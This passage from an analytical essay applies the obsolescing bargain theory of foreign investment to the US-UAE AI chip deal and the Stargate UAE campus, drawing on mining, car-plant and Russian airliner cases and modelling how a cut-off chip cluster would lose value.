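Chile was one of many developing countries that took over foreign firms in this period. Between 1960 and 1976, governments in 76 developing countries forced owners to give up at least 1,535 firms, according to a 1980 study by Kobrin that Thomas and Worrall cite. The count included outright expropriation, forced sales, and contracts that governments reopened to change who owned the firm. These firms were worth 4.4% of all foreign-owned business in those countries. Another study put the share of assets taken without compensation between 1956 and 1972 at nearly 20%, but most of that was in Cuba. Takeovers were common, but outside a few countries they affected a small part of foreign investment.

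Expropriations then nearly stopped. Thomas and Worrall, writing in 1990, knew of no major one after 1978. They suggest that a glut of raw materials had made mines and oil fields less worth taking, and that governments had become keener to share the risk of losses with foreign companies.

Companies had also changed how they invested, so the decline does not show that host governments had become weaker. In the 1970s many foreign firms took less than half of a project, which gave a government less to seize. Others signed "fade-in" agreements that transferred ownership to the host gradually. The Andean Pact countries, including Chile and Peru, required new foreign firms to sell 51% of their shares over fifteen to twenty years. Under such an agreement, the bargain shifts toward the host as Vernon predicted, but both sides have agreed to the shift in advance and it is not recorded as an expropriation.

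### Car plants and other factories

Manufacturing is a harder test for the theory than oil or mining. In 1979, Douglas Bennett and Kenneth Sharpe studied negotiations between the Mexican government and foreign car makers. Kobrin statistically compared many countries in 1987, and Vachani, in *Enhancing the Obsolescing Bargain Theory* (1995), tracked foreign companies in India over time.

| Study | Sample | Measure | Result |
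|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett and Sharpe | The Mexican government and foreign car makers | Outcomes of negotiations, in a case study | The government was strongest at entry, and the companies gained power later |
| Kobrin | 563 subsidiaries of US manufacturers in 49 developing countries | Share of the subsidiary that the US parent owned | No built-in erosion of the kind seen in natural resources |
| Vachani | Subsidiaries of US, British and other European companies in India, 1973–85 | Level of foreign ownership, and the proportion retained over time | The bargain eroded, but less for technology-intensive firms and large investments |

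The Mexican government's main asset was access to its car market, which it could withhold only until it let the foreign car makers in. Once they had built plants, they bought from local suppliers and sold through local businesses, whose owners then had a reason to defend them. Eden and colleagues add that the companies could keep promising further transfers of technology. Like the oil companies in Saudi Arabia, the car makers had sunk investments in the host country, but part of the Mexican economy now depended on them.

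A Gulf data centre might gain local allies in a similar way if banks, ministries and start-ups came to rely on it. That could protect a US cloud company from its host, but not the host from the US government, because local reliance would only make losing the next chip shipment more harmful.

Kobrin's larger sample helps to check whether Mexico was unusual. He started with 203 large US companies, dropped oil, mining and some other firms, and surveyed those that had factories in developing countries. Because ownership cannot exceed 100%, a parent that owned all of its subsidiary might have had just enough bargaining power to do so, or much more than it needed, and the statistics had to allow for this. Mexico and Brazil made up a third of the observations, but allowing for them separately barely changed the results.

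Ownership is an imperfect measure of who won. As Kobrin recognised, a company that owns 60% has done badly if it wanted 100% and well if it would have settled for 66%. The sample also leaves out eleven firms that Kobrin contacted because they no longer manufactured in developing countries. If any of them had left because of pressure from a host government, the study missed some of the cases in which the bargain had eroded most.

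Vachani's results conflict with Kobrin's on the main question, since the position of foreign manufacturers in India did weaken. Method may explain part of the difference. A company that cuts its stake from 100% to 60% over a decade can still look strong next to companies elsewhere, so a comparison between countries can miss a decline that shows up when a study follows the same firms. India had just passed restrictive legislation on foreign ownership, which may make it a poor guide to countries that had not. US firms also kept less of their ownership than British and other European firms.

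A company can also gain from selling shares. Vachani considered the benefits that companies received from the Indian government for reducing their stakes. A company might accept a smaller stake if it could then expand, and it could still control the technology. Similarly, a Gulf state could own all of a cluster and still need the US side for every upgrade.

The two studies agree more closely on technology. Vachani found that technology-intensive firms kept more of their ownership, which fits Kobrin's conclusion about industries where technology keeps changing. AI chips come from such an industry, but neither study covered a product that also needs a licence from the company's home government.

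Some companies have deliberately invested in stages so that they would have something new to offer when the government asked for better terms. Thomas and Worrall, whose formal model explains why investment may build up gradually, quote Moran's finding that chemical companies split projects this way even when it made little engineering or economic sense. Imperial Oil did the same in Canada. It cancelled its Cold Lake tar sands project in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government introduced the National Energy Program. It later resumed the project in six stages because, an executive explained, "We want to make sure the incentives are still there."

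Staging like this costs the company money because it builds less, or later, than would be efficient. Chip suppliers get much of the benefit without deliberate staging, because each new generation of chips gives them something new to offer.

### Western-owned airliners in Russia

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian airlines were flying many aircraft rented from foreign leasing companies. Western sanctions forced the companies to end the leases, but in March Russia banned the export of the aircraft, so the companies could not get them back.

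Mobility protected the oil companies that moved their drilling rigs out of Canada, but it did not protect the foreign owners of airliners in Russia. An airliner is about as mobile as a large investment can be, since it can fly out of the country, yet Russia's ban trapped the aircraft almost overnight. A host government could stop AI chips at the airport just as easily, so their owner can rely on mobility only if it moves them out before the host decides to keep them.

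The best figures come from a London case, *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims*. After a five-month trial, Butcher (2025) ruled on six actions that lessors had brought against their insurers. The actions concerned 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines, insured for more than $4.5 billion. The lessors had rented them to 18 Russian airlines, according to the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court (2025).

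The lessors had two kinds of cover, "all risks" and war risks, and much of the dispute was about which should pay. Insurance Journal's *Insurers Must Pay Up for Jets Seized by Russia, UK Judge Rules* (2025) reports that the judge attributed the loss to Russia's export ban, so the war-risks insurers had to pay and the all-risks insurers did not.

This mattered a great deal to AerCap, the Irish leasing company with the largest claim. The Legal 500 explains that AerCap had mainly sought the full $3.5 billion value of its aircraft under its all-risks cover, because its war-risks cover stopped at $1.2 billion. It was entitled to about $1 billion, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AerCap's $1 billion award in insurance case* (2025). That was less than a third of what it had sought, and it came more than three years after the loss. Insurance shifted part of the lessors' loss to insurers,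 but Russia kept the aircraft.

Russia also found the aircraft useful. 4 Pump Court wrote in June 2025 that most of them were still in Russia and carrying passengers. They had been flying for three years even though sanctions barred Boeing and Airbus from supplying parts and technical support.

An airline in that position can use up its stock of parts, buy others through intermediaries, or take them from grounded aircraft, but none of these fully replaces the manufacturer. Stripping one aircraft to repair another shrinks the fleet, and parts from intermediaries may cost more or lack reliable records. The effect on safety is harder to see, because an airline can postpone maintenance for some time before anything goes wrong. The fact that most of the aircraft still fly is therefore good evidence that a cut-off does not ground a fleet quickly, but weak evidence that the fleet is as safe as it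 was or can continue like this for decades.

The order of events may also have affected Russia's choice. By the time it banned the export of the aircraft, sanctions had already ended the leases and the supply of parts. Returning the aircraft would not by itself have restored either, so Russia gave up little by keeping them. Sri Lanka had reasoned in much the same way about US aid in 1963. Similarly, if the US stopped chip shipments to a Gulf state that still hosted US-owned chips, the host would have less reason to respect the owner's rights. If the host seized the chips first, the US government could still withhold all future shipments.

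### How far aircraft resemble chips

A large cluster contains thousands of similar components, so its operator could repair some servers with parts from others, as airlines take parts from grounded aircraft to repair the rest. In the first months after a cut-off, a cluster and a fleet might hold up similarly.

The comparison with airliners doesn't hold over several years, because an airliner stays useful for decades. A jet that Russia kept in 2022 can carry about as many passengers in 2030, as long as it remains airworthy. A cluster cut off from new chips could earn less each year, even if every chip in it still worked.

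Russian airlines are also sheltered from some competition, because a passenger flying between two Russian cities has to choose among the airlines that serve the route. But a company renting computing power can often send its work to a data centre in another country. A Gulf government that kept a cluster for its own use, particularly for defence or public services, would be in a position closer to Russia's. It might accept slower and more expensive computation for years, much as Russia has accepted a fleet without the makers' support.

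## The Abu Dhabi AI campus: who has sunk what

The oil companies, Kennecott and the aircraft lessors all put their own property within a host government's reach, but much of the property at the AI campus under construction in Abu Dhabi is Emirati. In Vernon's theory, a foreign company sinks the money, so applying it here requires working out first who paid for what.

### The deal of May 2025

US President Donald Trump and UAE President Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed unveiled the campus on 15 May 2025. The US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a ten-square-mile site with 5 gigawatts of data centres, the largest such project outside the United States. The Emirati company G42 builds the campus and operates it with several US companies. The deal reserves the computing power for US hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and other approved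 cloud providers.

G42 is very close to the Emirati state. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls it. G42's businesses include Khazna, which builds data centres and rents out space in them, and Core42, which rents out computing power (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, 2025). In Vernon's cases the host government bargained with a foreign company, but here the main investor and the host government are almost the same party.

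The forerunner of the 2025 deal was Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024, which came with a seat on G42's board. G42 promised to end its ties with China's Huawei, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). It also sold its stakes in Chinese firms such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. An assurance agreement, drawn up in consultation with both governments, set binding standards on cybersecurity and export controls, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. But Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* notes that control of the Chinese stakes passed to a new investment vehicle controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon, who also controls G42.

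The best-known number in the 2025 deal, 500,000 chips a year, comes from press reports. Two days before the announcement, Fortune (2025) reported that the Trump administration was considering letting the UAE import that many of the most advanced chips each year until 2027. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* gives G42's share as one fifth, with the rest going to US companies operating on the campus. An earlier US plan was for about 100,000 chips a year in total. According to The Star, some US officials felt the United States had not received enough in return for the increase.

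Each exporter needed a licence for the 500,000 chips that Patel and colleagues called a guaranteed quota. G42 waited six months for its first approval, which covered about a third of what its one-year share would have been.

The first part of the campus is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* names G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank as partners. G42 builds the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, and Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems, according to the official Emirati announcement, *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025). Reuters puts the cost at $30 billion. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) estimates $37.9 billion, including $7.6 billion for the first 200 megawatts.

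### Who paid, who owns and who operates

G42 said in May 2025 that it would pay for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). The partners have disclosed much less about the rest. The table covers Stargate UAE as of December 2026, and its last column shows how far each item is sunk.

| Item | Who paid | Who owns it | Who operates it | Who could move or resell it |
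|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | G42 is developing the site | Nobody can move it |
| Power (nuclear, solar and gas) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Nobody can easily move the plants, but their owner could sell the electricity to others |
| Buildings | G42 | Probably G42, through Khazna | OpenAI and Oracle | Nobody can move them, but the owner could rent them to another approved tenant |
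| Chips | Undisclosed | Probably G42, in Epoch AI's judgement; Oracle may own some | OpenAI and Oracle | The owner, if both the US and Emirati governments allow it |
| AI models | The companies that developed them | The same companies | OpenAI, for its own models | OpenAI could run its models in another country |
| Customer contracts | OpenAI is the anchor tenant; its rent is undisclosed | Undisclosed | OpenAI and Oracle | The US companies could serve many customers from other sites |

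The chips matter most because they are usually the most expensive part of an AI cluster. The evidence about who owns them conflicts. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of advanced chips in the UAE. Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reported that the first licences went to American customers, including Oracle. But The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) quoted Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, telling Congress in February 2026 about clusters in the UAE "used and owned by G42".

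Both may be true of different chips. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that the 35,000 chips approved for G42 in November 2025 would fill about 100 megawatts. That is half of Stargate UAE's first phase. Until the US government relaxed its rules in July 2026, G42 would have needed either another approval or another company's chips to fill the other half. Oracle is the obvious candidate to have supplied those chips.

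### The host as the exposed investor

The power station owner in the earlier example lost its outside option by building beside the coal mine. G42 did something similar when it put up buildings designed for AI chips. If it also owns the chips, the Emirati side has paid for most of what is hard to move, while OpenAI can run its models elsewhere.

OpenAI could use this to ask for a lower rent. How much lower would depend on what another tenant would pay, and the deal limits which tenants G42 can accept. G42 has tried to attract more tenants and suppliers. In October 2025, Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) described advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and the chip companies AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm about joining the campus. A second large tenant would make G42 less dependent on OpenAI. But all five companies are American, so signing one would do little to reduce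 G42's dependence on the US government.

That dependence is the larger exposure. An AI data centre without chips earns almost nothing, and one with ageing chips loses customers to newer sites. Whenever G42 needs another shipment, the US government can make a new demand, even one unrelated to chips.

A long contract could protect G42 against its tenant, OpenAI. If OpenAI had agreed to pay for ten years whether or not it used the cluster, it would have much less to gain by threatening to leave. The partners have not disclosed how long OpenAI's commitment lasts or what it would owe if it left early. Even a strong contract with OpenAI would not oblige the US government to allow exports of new chips.

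The classic bargain still applies to some US companies. If Oracle owns a large part of the first 200 megawatts, it has expensive equipment on Emirati soil that the UAE could trap there, as Russia trapped the airliners. Microsoft is a clearer case. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft plans to invest $15.2 billion in technology in the UAE and had built up more than 21,000 Nvidia chips there under licences from the Biden administration. Those chips give customers access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

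The Emirati government also has a host's ordinary powers over everyone on the site, including control of the border, the police and much of the energy system. But if the UAE cut the power to Stargate UAE or drove out its operators, it would damage a project it had largely paid for. When Saudi Arabia pressed Aramco in 1973, by contrast, most of the capital at risk was American.

### Emirati money in the United States

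The UAE has also agreed to sink money in the United States. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) sets out a commitment to invest in, build or finance US data centres "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". Matching the full 5-gigawatt campus would cost about $190 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the cost per gigawatt and assuming that US sites cost about the same. The Star instead describes the commitment as one dollar of Emirati investment for each dollar of chips shipped. This second version is easier to enforce because the US government can check the investment against each batch of licences.

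Both versions belong to a much larger pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The UAE's annual economic output is about $540 billion, so keeping the pledge would take about a quarter of that output every year. The pledge is also forty times the $35 billion of direct investment that the UAE had in the United States in 2023. The UAE has not broken the total down into specific projects. The total is therefore a poor guide to what the country will spend, but US negotiators can cite it when they want more.

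Some of the Emirati money has reached the US. In July 2026 a group including BlackRock and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX completed its purchase of Aligned, a US data-centre company valued at $40 billion, and committed another $5 billion to the business (Rahman, 2026, *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition*). EnterpriseAM reports that MGX is also helping to fund the first $100 billion of the US Stargate project and took part in a $6.6 billion funding round for OpenAI. Inquirer describes a $25 billion US energy and data-centre initiative by an American private equity firm and ADQ, an Emirati state fund that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs. G42's Core42 had already set up in Texas and upstate New York.

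This reverses the usual roles in Vernon's theory, since the US government is the host and a data centre in Virginia is as immovable as one in Abu Dhabi. In a serious dispute, it could freeze the assets or restrict what their Emirati owners may do with them. The owners have some protection, since US courts would hear their case and partners such as BlackRock would also stand to lose. Kennecott sought similar protection in Chile by bringing in Japanese and European lenders, but this did not stop the takeover.

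The investments also give the UAE influence. Patel and colleagues argue that the data-centre projects of 2025 and 2026 were too large for even the biggest US cloud companies to fund alone. Companies that hope to raise Emirati money have a reason to lobby for Emirati access to chips. OpenAI's reason is especially strong because Abu Dhabi supplies some of its capital and some of its computing sites. But the UAE, like Anaconda in Chile, can threaten to withhold only money it has not yet invested.

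### Licences in stages

The Commerce Department used the same logic with chips, releasing them in batches. In September 2025 Microsoft secured licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, an older Nvidia chip, according to The National's *UAE secures Nvidia GPUs* (2025). The chips themselves were GB300s, which are more powerful, so there were far fewer of them.

Most of the deal was still held up in early October. investingLive (2025), a market news site summarising a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had tied export approvals to pending Emirati investments. A week later, news broke that the United States had approved licences for several billion dollars' worth of chips. A US official told Bloomberg that the approval followed concrete Emirati plans to invest a matching amount in the United States. None of the chips were for G42, and further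 licences would depend partly on how the investment plans developed.

The US Commerce Department approved chip purchases by G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, on 19 November 2025. Accounts differ on whether the limit of 35,000 chips applied to each company or to both together. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says "Both companies are receiving approvals to purchase the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300 chips, and the plural "approvals" suggests that each company got its own. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) confirms this, citing the department for a figure of 35,000 for each company. Together, the two companies could therefore buy the equivalent of up to 70,000 GB300s, a limit on computing power rather than on the number of chips.

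On the same day, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (Al Otaiba, 2025) listed Emirati investments in US data centres, energy and chip manufacturing as part of the same partnership. The UAE's ambassador, like Lutnick, evidently saw the two halves of the deal as linked.

The approval also came with security and reporting conditions. G42 has been testing a system that gives US officials a live view of what runs on its chips, using cryptography to track each workload. Helberg called it voluntary. Patel and colleagues warn that someone with physical access to a chip can easily fake its reported location, and they also recommend inspections. Monitoring makes G42's next approval more likely, but it also makes it easier for US officials to discover a breach and refuse that approval.

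The first chips for G42 took nearly six more months. Al Otaiba announced their arrival on 8 May 2026 but did not say how many there were. The South China Morning Post identified them as Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra model. Just Security reports that G42 had received no more chips by July, fourteen months after the deal. That month the US government let the Emirati government and approved companies buy advanced chips without a licence, according to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*.

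Staging clearly gave the US government leverage, since the UAE firmed up its investment plans while it waited. It is less clear how much of the delay was deliberate, because officials in several departments also worried about the UAE's ties to China, and the war with Iran disrupted shipping from the end of February. The delay had drawbacks for the US side too. Nvidia wanted the sales, and the wait frustrated both Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

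Money may also have moved privately. Just Security notes that before the November approvals, Sheikh Tahnoon had paid half a billion dollars for part of a cryptocurrency company started by the Trump family and the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy. The timing does not prove that the purchase influenced the decision. But Bhaumik and colleagues' formula, which gives weight to a ruling elite's private benefits, could in principle apply to other states as well as the host states it was meant for.

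### Buildings and chips at the end of 2026

*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December 2026 that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete. Khazna made the slightly narrower claim that it had finished the main construction stages, according to Al-Ittihad's *«جي 42» تستكمل مرحلة إنشائية رئيسة في مجمّع الذكاء الاصطناعي الإماراتي الأميركي* (2026). Neither claim shows that the chips are installed and running.

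Khazna is close to its original schedule, which called for 200 megawatts in 2026. The UAE Embassy puts the 2026 figure at 500 megawatts, but G42, OpenAI and Epoch AI all put it at 200. In October 2025 G42 expected to finish the whole gigawatt in three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). Epoch AI's central estimate is January 2028. By October 2026 G42 had not published the project's cost or named any overseas customers, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

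The other 4 gigawatts are much less certain. Four people told Reuters that after the Iranian attacks on Gulf data centres, the UAE would probably spread that capacity across the country instead of building it all on one campus. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned.

The completed buildings can hold only 4% of the capacity announced in May 2025, so each side can still withhold most of what it promised.

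### What each side could threaten

A 2025 Just Security article said that leverage might shift as the deals proceeded, and listed what each side could do if dissatisfied. The US government could withdraw or limit export licences, while the Gulf states could freeze payments, return to Chinese suppliers, or try to seize the chips. The article also said that US officials who distrusted the deals might slow approvals or add conditions, which is roughly what happened over the following year.

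Each threat is strongest at a different time. Withholding licences worked well in 2025, when G42 had a building site but no chips. It would work again whenever customers began to demand a newer generation of chips. In between, a host with a full and fairly new cluster could hold out for a while. Withholding licences also means lost sales for US chip companies, so they will usually press the US government to give way.

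Freezing payments works best for the UAE at the start, while most of the $1.4 trillion is unspent. It could freeze chip purchases as well as investment in the United States, but the United States would probably respond to either by stopping shipments. Exchanging chips for investment in small batches limits what either side can gain by cheating. If the UAE took one batch and then broke its promise, it would lose all the later ones. Economists call this a self-enforcing agreement because each side keeps it to protect its future gains, without needing a court. It lasts only while both sides expect later batches to be worth having. The July 2026 rule weakened this arrangement by removing the licence that the Commerce Department had used to pace the batches.

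Turning to China was a weak threat for the UAE in 2025. Huawei was offering customers there a few thousand older chips and remote access to better ones in China, and the UAE had agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for US technology. In May 2026 Al Otaiba went further and said, "we are not hedging, we are not diversifying". This may help win US trust, but it also gives up some bargaining power by making a threat to turn to China less credible.

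The form a seizure would take depends on who owns the chips. If Oracle owns them, the UAE could expropriate them. If G42 owns them, the UAE would instead break its agreement on who may use them, by removing OpenAI and Oracle and running the cluster itself. Just Security suggested that US officials might particularly fear this if G42 owned the whole cluster and US companies only rented their parts. G42 already has data-centre and cloud businesses, whereas Iran's oil industry had to start almost from nothing when the British staff left Abadan. But OpenAI could immediately cut off access to its newest models, and the UAE would be left with chips that lose value every year.

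The US threat could also come from people who had no part in the deal. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, reported in November that members of Congress were pushing to add several chip-control bills to the annual defence act. The UAE will also have to keep buying chips after the administration that signed the agreement leaves office.

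## A chip cluster cut off from resupply: a worked example

The UAE's gain from seizing a cluster would depend on how fast the chips lose value. At 5% a year, they could earn money for more than a decade. At 40% a year, most of their earning power would disappear within three years. This example assumes a cluster of 35,000 GB300s, the number the US Commerce Department let G42 buy in November 2025, and that the US side stops sending new chips, spare parts, software updates and technical support soon after the cluster opens.

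Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72 chips that draw 132 to 140 kilowatts each, according to Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*. The cluster therefore fills about 486 racks and draws 64 to 68 megawatts, not counting cooling. The B300, the type of chip in a GB300 system, rented for $10.85 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price the cluster would bring in about $3.3 billion a year if customers rented every chip around the clock, though a single tenant renting the whole cluster for years would pay less. Epoch AI's estimate for Stargate UAE implies that a site of about 70 megawatts costs about $2.7 billion.

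After the cut-off, parts fail, the chips earn less as better ones reach the market, and the cluster falls behind the largest clusters elsewhere. These declines can happen at very different speeds.

### Failing parts

The closest public record is Meta's *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), which describes a recurring training job on about 32,000 chips, close to the size of this cluster. The job had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, or about nine a day in total, with eight chips to a server. Hardware caused 78% of them, and the most common source was the memory attached to the chips. The job still spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training, because Meta's software quickly found faulty servers and removed them.

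Many of these interruptions did no lasting damage. Rebooting fixed most of the operating-system faults, and seven machines produced all 37 interruptions from numerical errors. The important figure after a cut-off is how often a machine needs a part that the operator cannot get. IBM has reported hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its own AI clusters. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures, notes that many of these failures required repair by the vendor.

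The 35,000 chips sit in about 8,750 trays of four. At IBM's rates, between 175 and 440 trays would fail each month. The table shows how much of the cluster would still work if staff could repair none of the failed trays, and how much if they could repair nine in ten.

| Monthly failure rate | Share repaired | Working after one year | Working after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 78% | 48% |
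| 5% | None | 54% | 16% |
| 2% | Nine in ten | 98% | 93% |
| 5% | Nine in ten | 94% | 83% |

The repair rate therefore matters more than the failure rate, but nobody has published a repair rate for a cluster cut off from its supplier. At first the operator could rely on spares. RDP, an Indian server company that has an interest in selling support, suggests keeping one spare tray or board for every 32 to 64 chips, which would give this cluster about 550 to 1,100 spares. If failures occurred at the rates of IBM's machines, which used earlier chips, and each failure used up one spare, the spares would last between one and six months. After that, staff would have to strip some racks to repair others.

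Newer chips are not necessarily more reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, goes less than a third as long between memory errors as the older A100. The trays in a GB300 rack also work as one linked machine. Google Cloud's *A developer’s guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* warns that operators of such racks have to manage several connected trays together, where they could once treat each machine separately. Cables and network parts fail too. Even if each network link lasted five years on average, a cluster with 35,000 links would lose one about every 75 minutes.

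Operators normally send much of this back to the manufacturer. At the end of 2025, Nvidia had $8.22 billion set aside for warranty claims on all its products, according to BGR's *Nvidia's Newest GPUs Are Costing 1,000% More In Warranty Claims*. RDP puts the typical server warranty at three years, so an operator cut off in the first year would lose most of that cover.

Spare parts do not solve every problem. Meta lost more and more storage drives to a bug in their firmware, the software built into a device. The bug left the drives unable to save anything. Fixing such a bug requires new firmware from the manufacturer, and a spare drive with the old firmware would eventually fail in the same way.

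Better software can also get more work out of the same chips. When Meta ran training jobs on about 100,000 chips, it expected a failure every 18 minutes and needed 10 of those minutes to restart, so it trained for only 44% of the time. Salpekar and colleagues restarted only the group of chips that contained the fault, which raised useful time to 80%. After a cut-off, a host could still read their published paper, but it would lose access to Nvidia's engineers and to any updates Nvidia kept for licensed customers.

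Failures also do less harm if the host uses the cluster to run finished models. Training usually requires every chip to work at once, but when running finished models, a cluster with a broken rack can still handle user questions, only fewer of them.

### What older chips earn

Better chips usually push down the rent on older ones. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that Nvidia's Rubin generation does about 3.5 times as many low-precision calculations a second as the GB200, and about 1.6 times as many at a higher precision. If the two cost the same to buy and run, a GB200's owner would have to cut its rent by 71% to match Rubin's price for low-precision work, or by 38% for higher-precision work. Rubin will probably cost more, which would make the cuts smaller.

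Second-hand prices show how much value older chips can lose. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper about building cheap clusters from discarded chips, tracked eBay prices for two of Nvidia's older models. By March 2026 the V100, released in 2018, had lost 99.4% of its launch price and sold for $60 in bulk. One version of the A100, released in 2020, had lost 84.2% and sold for $1,900. The chips lost value faster as they aged.

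But in the same month, older chips were unusually expensive to rent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract had risen from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35. Some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier, and a few were committing until 2028. Most people in the market had expected rents to fall, because the newer Blackwell chips produced computing power much more cheaply.

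SemiAnalysis attributes the shortage partly to demand from AI agents, which run for long periods and use far more computing power than a chat. Supply was also tight. Memory prices had risen four- or fivefold in a year, and server makers raised prices by more than the added cost of the memory. As a result, some cloud companies delayed or dropped new clusters, and customers had to keep renting old ones.

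Other evidence also suggests that AI chips have long useful lives. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* reports that the H100 has kept nearly 80% of its original value after about four years. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that A100s shipped six years earlier were still running at full capacity, according to Blockworks' *Friday charts*. Owners often train models on a chip for a year or so, then move it to the easier work of running them. In MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve*, a cloud executive says the company still uses chips that it has fully written off in its accounts. Kress and the executive benefit if investors believe that old chips last, but the rents and renewals show that customers still pay for them.

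Blockworks also cites a report that the A100 has kept most of its value, which is hard to reconcile with the eBay prices. The two may cover different goods, since eBay listings are for single cards and the paper priced only the version with less memory. A complete, connected cluster could well be worth more than its chips sold separately. If so, the eBay prices understate what a host would gain from a working cluster and better indicate what it would get by selling the parts.

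Two indices of the hourly rent for a B200, a slightly older Blackwell chip, diverged in late 2026. In the three months to early December, one rose from $6.38 to $8.92 and the other from $5.52 to $6.62, according to *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report based on a TechCrunch article. On the lower index, and allowing for the B300's higher rent, the example cluster would bring in about $2.3 billion a year instead of $3.3 billion.

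In November, however, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. The outlet's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* then cited brokers who said some AI start-ups were quietly trying to offload servers they had committed to rent. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, pointed out that chip rents had risen during the year while the price of AI models' output had plunged. AI companies can pay more for chips and charge less for that output only while investors cover the difference or each chip produces much more than before.

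Cloud companies' accounting falls between these extremes. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), they spread the cost of accelerators over five or six years. On a six-year schedule, the chips are still on the books at half their purchase price after three years. The investor Michael Burry expected the chips to be obsolete within two or three years, and accused the industry of inflating its profits. *Mind The GAAP Again* (2026), a blog post, makes a similar case using Bitcoin mining, where machines earned most of their money early but their owners wrote them down by equal amounts each year.

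Four-year-old H100s have so far held up better than Burry predicted. But chips have been scarce for much of that time, and V100s were worth little after eight years. A host's gain from seizing new chips in 2026 would depend on uncertain prices in 2029.

### Falling rank

The cluster's rents can rise even as it falls behind the largest clusters. For example, H100 rents rose nearly 40% in early 2026, although labs had turned to Blackwell for their newest clusters.

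The example cluster would be smaller from the start than the largest ones being built. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on networks for AI chips, says that OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Meta are racing to build single training clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators. A cluster of 35,000 has about a third as much computing power as one of 100,000 with the same chips. If the larger cluster switched to Rubin and the smaller one could not, the smaller one would have about 22% as much computing power at the higher precision and 10% at the lower one. Both percentages are calculated as if the GB300 were equal to the GB200, so the real gap may be slightly smaller.

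How much a host's rank in computing power matters depends on what it wants to do with the chips. A ministry that translates documents or analyses satellite images needs enough computing power for the job, however much other countries have. A government that wants to train one of the world's best models, or to defend itself against attackers using the best models, would fall further behind every year.

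### The Thomas and Worrall model

A country hosting a chip cluster has to weigh what it could take now against what it would lose later. Thomas and Worrall formally modeled this choice for foreign investment in general. In their model, a company decides each year how much to invest, and output depends partly on luck. The host then either accepts its agreed payment or seizes all the output. No court can enforce the agreement, but if the host seizes the output, the company never invests there again.

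Write y for the year's output, t for the payment to the host, and V for the value next year of all that the host then expects from the deal. Let α, a number between 0 and 1, be what the host would give today for one unit next year. The host keeps its promise if

t + αV ≥ y

so the payment plus the future has to be worth at least as much as everything the host could take today. The company also has to expect some profit, or it will leave. An agreement that passes both tests every year is self-enforcing.

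The company's best plan is to invest little at first and delay its payments to the host. A small investment leaves little to seize, and the promise of later payments gives the host a reason not to seize it. As those payments get closer, keeping the deal becomes worth more to the host, so the company can risk a larger investment. Under this plan, investment rises or stays the same over time.

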